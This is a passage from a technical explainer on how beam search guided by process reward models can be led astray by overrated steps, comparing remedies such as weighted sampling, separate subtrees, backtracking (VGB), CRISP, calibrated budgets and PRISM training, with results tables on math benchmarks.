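At the lowest temperature the lottery nearly always picks one of the top two. At the highest it almost ignores the scores.

They also tried scoring a prefix by the solution it leads to. The policy model completes each prefix once, and the verifier scores the finished solution. The program then ranks prefixes by λr + (1 − λ)v, where r is the score of the finished solution, v is the prefix's own score, and λ sets their relative weight. With λ = 1, only the finished solution counts. This resembles a lookahead search that always continues to the end of the solution. Compared with ordinary beam search, the policy model writes three times as many steps per candidate if every solution has five steps, and 5.5 times as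 many if every solution has ten.

They tested both methods with DeepSeekMath 7B and an OVM, using 64 candidates and 8 survivors per round. They measured selection accuracy, which counts a cut as successful if it keeps at least one viable prefix when one exists. The table gives the gain over strict ranking in percentage points. For the last two columns, the training problems did not include the level tested.

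| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, T = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Lottery, T = 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Lottery, T = 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Completed solution, λ = 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Completed solution, λ = 0.75 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Completed solution, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The T = 10 row is the most surprising. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no candidate can be more than about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as any other, so the program is choosing almost at random. Yet it kept a viable prefix more often than strict ranking did on all four sets of problems. Either the OVM's top eight prefixes were often so similar that they all failed together, or the OVM ranked viable prefixes below the others, but the table doesn't show which.

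Selection accuracy also doesn't measure coverage or accuracy on final answers, so the temperature with the best selection accuracy could give a search that is worse than not searching. Even random cuts lower a search's coverage, because the solutions they leave share openings. A useful temperature would have to preserve enough of the verifier's good judgments to make up for this loss, and finding one requires running the whole search.

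Scoring completed solutions helped less, even though it takes more compute. The same verifier scores both the prefix and the finished solution, so its errors on finished solutions go uncorrected. The method worked best when the program did not use the prefix's own score, which suggests that this OVM scored finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones.

Particle filtering is a more developed form of the lottery. The program extends every prefix by one step, scores the results, and draws a new set of the same size with replacement, so a high-scoring prefix may appear several times and a low-scoring one not at all. Park and colleagues describe work by Puri and colleagues that applies this method to language models, treating a partial solution as an uncertain state to estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that sampling works better with imperfect verifiers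 than searching for the highest score.

How well random resampling limits the loss depends on the temperature. Suppose that 1 of 64 prefixes contains an overrated mistake and scores 0.95, while the other 63 score 0.5. At T = 1, the flawed prefix fills on average 1.6 of the 64 places in the next set. If its descendants keep scoring 0.95, then in a large pool with the same starting proportions they make up about 13% of the prefixes after five rounds and 59% after ten. At T = 0.1, they reach 59% after one round. In ordinary beam search with eight survivors, the flawed prefix fills one place at the first cut, and its descendants can fill all eight at the second. A higher temperature therefore delays the takeover, perhaps until after a short solution has ended, but it also slows the spread of steps that deserve their high scores.

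### Keeping subtrees apart

The Hugging Face team's *diverse verifier tree search* limits copying by preventing prefixes with different openings from competing:

1. The policy model writes N first steps, and the program divides them into N/M groups of M.
2. Within each group, the program keeps the step with the highest score.
3. The policy model writes M continuations of that step, which become the group's new candidates.
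4. The program repeats the selection and continuation separately in every group until the solutions end.

With N = 256 and M = 4, this produces 64 subtrees. Beam search with the same settings also keeps 64 prefixes per round, but all 64 can descend from one first step. In the subtree version, each prefix always descends from a separate first step, although some of these steps may contain the same text.

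Using separate subtrees changes the result of the earlier example, in which the policy model writes one bad first step that keeps the highest score. In beam search with four-step solutions, 64 of the 256 final solutions began with that step, which was enough to win the weighted vote. Separate subtrees keep the step within its own group, so only 4 final solutions begin with it. With the same scores as before, the wrong answer has a weight of about 4 and the right one about 60.

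A larger budget also adds subtrees instead of making each selection stricter, since the program always keeps one of M candidates. In the team's tests, separate subtrees did better than ordinary beam search at large budgets but worse at small ones. We would expect this pattern if shared openings cause much of the loss.

The method helps less when the verifier consistently underrates sound steps. Suppose 30% of first steps are sound and the verifier ranks every one of them below every unsound step. Beam search would keep 64 steps, all unsound. A subtree would keep a sound step only if all four of its candidates were sound, which happens 0.8% of the time, so at least one of 64 subtrees would keep a sound step in 41% of attempts. Independent sampling would almost always include one. A subtree that goes wrong also uses its full share of the budget, because it continues to the end.

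### Going back to an earlier prefix

A search that could undo its choices would not need to get every cut right. Rohatgi and colleagues designed such a method, called VGB, which moves back and forth through a tree of prefixes:

1. The program starts with an empty prefix.
2. It gives going back one step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current prefix.
3. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the policy model's probability of writing that step, multiplied by the verifier's score for the resulting prefix.
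4. With probability one half it stays where it is. Otherwise it makes one of the possible moves, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
5. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the current prefix if that is a complete solution, and otherwise starts again.

The chance of staying put is there for mathematical reasons. When there are too many possible next steps to list, the program samples some and accepts or rejects them to approximate the same choice.

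A higher score for the current prefix makes the program more likely to go back, because the weight for going back rises with that score and competes with the weights for going forward. Suppose the current prefix scores 0.6, and two equally likely next steps lead to prefixes that score 0.9 and 0.3. Going back has a weight of 0.6, and the next steps have weights of 0.45 and 0.15. When the program moves, it goes back 50% of the time, takes the better step 37.5% of the time and the worse one 12.5% of the time. If the current prefix instead scores 0.9 and both next steps lead to prefixes that score 0.1, going back has a weight of 0.9 and going forward has a total weight of 0.1, so the program goes back in 90% of its moves. It therefore tends to abandon a prefix when all the continuations score much lower, which is a sign that the prefix was probably overrated.

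The method aims to sample complete solutions in proportion to the policy model's probability of writing them, multiplied by their final reward. If solutions are either right or wrong, this means returning right solutions in the same relative proportions as the policy model writes them. In the long run, the time the program spends at a complete solution depends only on that solution's probability and final score, because the only move from a complete solution is back to the prefix before it. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the program takes to reach this long-run behaviour, but not which solutions it then favours.

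Rohatgi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one assumes that the program has access to the exact final reward and that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Each run then takes a number of rounds that grows roughly with H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps in a solution. Because a run may end at an unfinished prefix, the program may need a number of runs proportional to H, for a total of about H³ rounds. A modified version reduces the total to H².

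This guarantee does not cover the errors that matter most for exploitation. If a wrong step has a 0.1% chance of leading to the right answer and scores 0.95, its score is too high by a factor of 950, and the fourth power of 950 is about 800 billion.

The weaker guarantee requires only that average errors be bounded, not that the final reward be exact. For overrating, this means that at each step the verifier's average score on ordinary samples must not be much higher than the policy model's success rate. A verifier can meet this condition even if it severely overrates a few rare steps. On a problem that the policy model solves 30% of the time, a hopeless first step that appears in 1% of samples and scores 0.95 raises the ratio of average score to success rate by only about 0.03. A separate condition limits how badly the verifier can underrate prefixes of good solutions.

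In return, the guarantee is much weaker, and the number of rounds grows with the fifth power of H. The program is guaranteed only not to make most good solutions too rare. With ten steps, ε = 0.5 and an allowance for missing 10% of the good solutions, "too rare" means more than 10,800 times as rare as they should be. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest following the method with best-of-n, which would still need a reliable way to choose among the results.

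One test of VGB used a small language model trained to write sequences of matching brackets, 80% of them square. The model had to complete an unfamiliar opening made up only of round brackets. Blockwise best-of-n and a sampler that never goes back were each tried at many settings, with up to 32 candidates per block, but no setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a short Python function. Both VGB and the sampler that never goes back had access to an exact check, so every result counted was valid. VGB's results came closer to the correct distribution of lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but were hardly more varied.

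Rohatgi and colleagues did not test the method on mathematics problems, and they note that its benefits mostly required more computation. Without an exact check on answers, it has the same weakness as the other methods at the end of a solution, because it still favors stopping at a wrong solution with a high final score.

### Building on complete solutions

Li and colleagues developed a method called CRISP in response to their finding that reward models give their highest scores to rare wrong answers. Instead of selecting after every step, it works with complete solutions:

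1. The policy model writes a batch of complete solutions.
2. The program groups them by final answer and adds up the normalized reward scores in each group.
3. If there are few enough different answers, it stops and returns the answer with the highest total.
4. Otherwise, it takes high-scoring solutions from the leading groups and uses their openings as prefixes.
5. The policy model completes those prefixes, and the program adds the new solutions to the old ones and repeats from the grouping in step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

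The first batch is an independent sample whose solutions stay in the pool, so later rounds can't reduce coverage below what that batch achieved. This avoids the usual pruning failure. Early stopping also protects easy problems, where the solutions soon agree and further search is unlikely to help much and may do harm.

The table compares accuracy on MATH and OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B as policy models.

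| Method | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Llama, MATH | Llama, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 31% | 57% | 16% |
| Best-of-n, PRM | 61% | 34% | 62% | 23% |
| Weighted best-of-n, PRM | 60% | 36% | 62% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, PRM | 71% | 31% | 57% | 19% |
| Beam search | 73% | 34% | 56% | 15% |
| CRISP, PRM | 76% | 39% | 67% | 26% |
| CRISP, outcome reward model | 70% | 36% | 49% | 18% |

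With the PRM, CRISP did best in every column. On MATH, it beat beam search by 3 points with Qwen and by 11 points with Llama, for which beam search had done worse than best-of-n.

Weighted best-of-n already adds up scores within groups, and here that made almost no difference by itself. Most of CRISP's gain must therefore come from the later rounds, in which the policy model continues selected openings. These results support the combination of selected openings and a pool that the program never prunes more than they support the grouping, which Li and colleagues present as the solution to rare overrated answers.

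CRISP still depends on the reward model. With the outcome reward model, it scored 8 points lower than a majority vote for Llama on MATH. CRISP can also reinforce a wrong answer if that answer is the most common one in the first batch, because the openings of those solutions can become the prefixes for the next batch, whose solutions then add to the same answer's total. This is most likely on hard problems. The comparison also gives only one accuracy for each method, so it doesn't show whether CRISP stays more accurate than the other methods as the budget grows.

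### Using search only where it helps

The program can also use unmodified beam search, but only on problems that suit it. Snell and colleagues chose a method for each of their five difficulty groups at each budget. They found the method that did best on half the problems in a group, applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Easy problems could then go to best-of-n and harder ones to beam search.

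With 16 generations, this nearly outperformed best-of-n with 64, a reduction of up to four times. At larger budgets, where beam search most needed a remedy, the benefit continued when problems were grouped by how often the policy model actually solved them. It shrank when difficulty was predicted from the PRM's scores, which is the only option when the answers are unknown.

The saving also leaves out the 2,048 solutions per problem that Snell and colleagues sampled to measure difficulty, whether or not they used the known answers. Including these would raise the total from 16 solutions to 2,064, about 32 times the budget of the best-of-64 baseline. They acknowledge the omission and suggest that the search could reuse these samples. A smaller sample would take less computation but give a rougher estimate. With 16 solutions to a problem that the policy model solves half the time, the measured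 success rate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

Mistakes in estimating difficulty can cancel the benefit of choosing a method for each problem. In the earlier example, independent sampling solved 99% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while beam search solved 92% and 36%. If the two kinds are equally common, always using beam search gives 64% accuracy, and choosing the better method every time gives 67.5%. If the program misclassifies one in five easy problems and one in five hard ones, accuracy is 63.2%, slightly worse than always using beam search.

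### Setting the budget from calibrated scores

Park and colleagues estimate difficulty without a large sample for each new problem. They first correct the PRM's tendency to overestimate success. Using 500 MATH training problems, they have a policy model complete many prefixes several times each and record how often it succeeds. They then replace the PRM's output layer with one that predicts quantiles of the success rate. For example, the true rate should fall below the predicted 10% quantile in about one case in ten, which makes that quantile a cautious estimate.

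If one solution succeeds with probability p, the number of independent solutions needed to include a right one with probability C is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. At C = 0.99, that is 2 solutions when p is 0.9, 7 when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. An overconfident PRM therefore sets the budget far too low. If it predicts 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the program samples 7 solutions, which include a right one only 52% of the time.

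With the original Qwen PRM, the formula allowed barely more than one solution per MATH-500 problem, and accuracy fell to that of a single sample. With calibrated scores and a limit of 64, the program used 23% to 64% of the full budget on average, depending on the policy model, and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. The calibrated PRM set only the budget, and the original PRM still ranked the solutions.

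For beam search, Park and colleagues adjust either the number of surviving prefixes or the number of continuations of each. Suppose eight prefixes survive and the lowest cautious estimate among them is 0.3. The formula gives a total of 13 solutions, so the policy model writes two continuations of each prefix instead of the usual eight. The next cut keeps eight of 16 candidates instead of eight of 64. The search therefore discards a smaller share of candidates when success looks likely, which is when beam search tends to make results worse.

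The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with up to 64 candidates. The adaptive search varies the number of continuations, and the last column gives its compute relative to ordinary beam search. The last two models imitate the long reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1.

| Policy model | Best-of-64 | Beam search | Adaptive beam search | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.6% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 99% |
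| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 58% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 70.2% | 85.4% | 40% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 37% |

Beam search outperformed best-of-64 with the four ordinary models but did worse with the two reasoning models, by 12.2 and 3.6 points. The adaptive version eliminated this deficit for the reasoning models with less than half as much sampling. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it raised their accuracy from 13.3% with beam search to 30.0% and 31.7%.

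Milder selection could explain these gains, which would fit the finding that stopping the search early helps on long traces. But calibration may also have changed the order of the prefixes, because the new output layer does more than rescale the old scores, and the rule that sets how many prefixes survive ranks them by their calibrated estimates. Running the smaller search with the original PRM's ranking would show which change mattered. The 500 calibration problems also come from the same source as MATH-500, though the gains on AIME suggest that the method doesn't depend entirely on familiar problems.

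One drawback is that the program allocates the most compute to problems where success looks least likely, so the search applies as much selection pressure to those problems as before. PRMs are often least reliable on the same problems.

### Training a PRM to overrate fewer steps

If overrated steps cause the loss, the most direct remedy is a PRM that overrates fewer of them. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the training data. In the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a solution with one wrong step usually contains many correct ones. A PRM trained to label steps one at a time is therefore trained mostly on correct examples and learns to accept steps too readily. On PRMBench, the Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of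 the wrong steps.

Their training method, PRISM, shows the PRM a correct and an incorrect next step for the same prefix and trains it to score the correct one higher. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80. Ordinary training treats 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards zero. PRISM tries only to widen the gap.

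To get more pairs without new human labels, Agrawal and colleagues also use a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct but doesn't belong immediately after the first line. This could reduce the reward for solutions that skip reasoning or jump to an answer, but it could also teach the PRM to reject a legitimate shortcut. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates easily and moves on to closer ones.

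| PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Paired training, without the extra pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary training, with the extra data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Neither the paired loss nor the extra data had much effect alone. Combining them with the gradual ordering lowered the share of wrong steps that the verifier accepted by 22 points, but the share of correct steps that it rejected nearly tripled. Overall results on ProcessBench barely changed. At the last reported stage of training, the combined score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on the GSM8K problems but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

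Agrawal and colleagues consider rejected correct steps a minor problem. They prove that, for best-of-n with an accept-or-reject verifier, rejecting right solutions only increases the number of samples needed, whereas accepting wrong ones sets the accuracy ceiling described earlier. This result holds when samples are independent, but not for beam search, where a rejected prefix may have been the last one that could reach the right answer.

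A search uses only the order of the scores, so these error rates at a fixed threshold are a rough guide. PRISM also made a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of thresholds, so it does more than lower every score. But the steps in its training pairs always share a prefix, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. The method therefore doesn't directly teach the PRM to compare steps that follow different prefixes, which beam search must do when it ranks candidates from many survivors.

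Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the PRM currently scores the wrong step higher, because these pairs make training unstable. The PRM therefore doesn't learn directly from the errors that a search is most likely to exploit, though training on easier pairs may correct some of them indirectly.

Agrawal and colleagues ran beam search guided by the original PRM and by PRISM on AIME 2024, 100 MATH-500 problems and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. PRISM did better on all three, and they report gains of up to 22% for guided search and up to 33% for best-of-n. It also helped when Llama 3.2 3B, a model from a different family than the PRM, wrote the solutions. The test sets are small (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems), and they did not test whether beam search with PRISM avoids falling behind best-of-n as the budget grows. Dalal and colleagues proposed a correction for bias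 in the selected scores but did not test it.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table compares how each change should affect overrated steps and the loss of sound openings, along with the evidence from mathematics problems.

| Change | Overrated steps | Loss of sound openings | Evidence on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | Spread more slowly at high temperatures | Less frequent | Selection accuracy, 64 candidates |
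| Scoring completed solutions | Lose their advantage if the end of the solution scores low | Slightly less frequent | Selection accuracy, 64 candidates |
| Separate subtrees | Can't spread to other subtrees | Much less frequent | Accuracy, up to 256 candidates |
| Backtracking | Can be abandoned later | Reversible | None |
| CRISP | Compete with groups of answers | First batch stays in the pool | Accuracy, one result per method |
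| Choice by difficulty | Avoided where search does harm | Avoided where search does harm | Accuracy, up to 256 generations |
| Calibrated budget | Face milder selection on easy problems | Less frequent on easy problems | Accuracy, up to 64 candidates |
| PRISM | Less common | Possibly more frequent | Accuracy of guided search |

Two of the changes are meant to correct the verifier's errors. Calibration reduces its tendency to overestimate success, while PRISM trains it to score correct steps above wrong ones. The changes to the search mostly limit how far one error can spread, so they can help whether the error is systematic or random. They are therefore easier to apply when the cause of a loss is unknown, but their success doesn't show how much of the loss was due to exploitation.

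Only some of these remedies have been tested at budgets where search loses its lead. Separate subtrees and choosing by difficulty both have accuracy results at budgets up to 256, where beam search fell level with or below best-of-n in the original experiment. The calibrated budget has results only at 64, but with the two reasoning models, beam search was already losing to best-of-n at that budget, and the adaptive version overtook it.

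When solutions are short and the budget is large, the simplest change to try is splitting the search into separate subtrees, which requires no retraining or estimate of difficulty. For long reasoning traces, there is better evidence for reducing the amount of selection. Either change could be combined with a PRM that gives fewer false positives, if that PRM is tested on the prefixes the search visits as well as on a benchmark of labelled steps.
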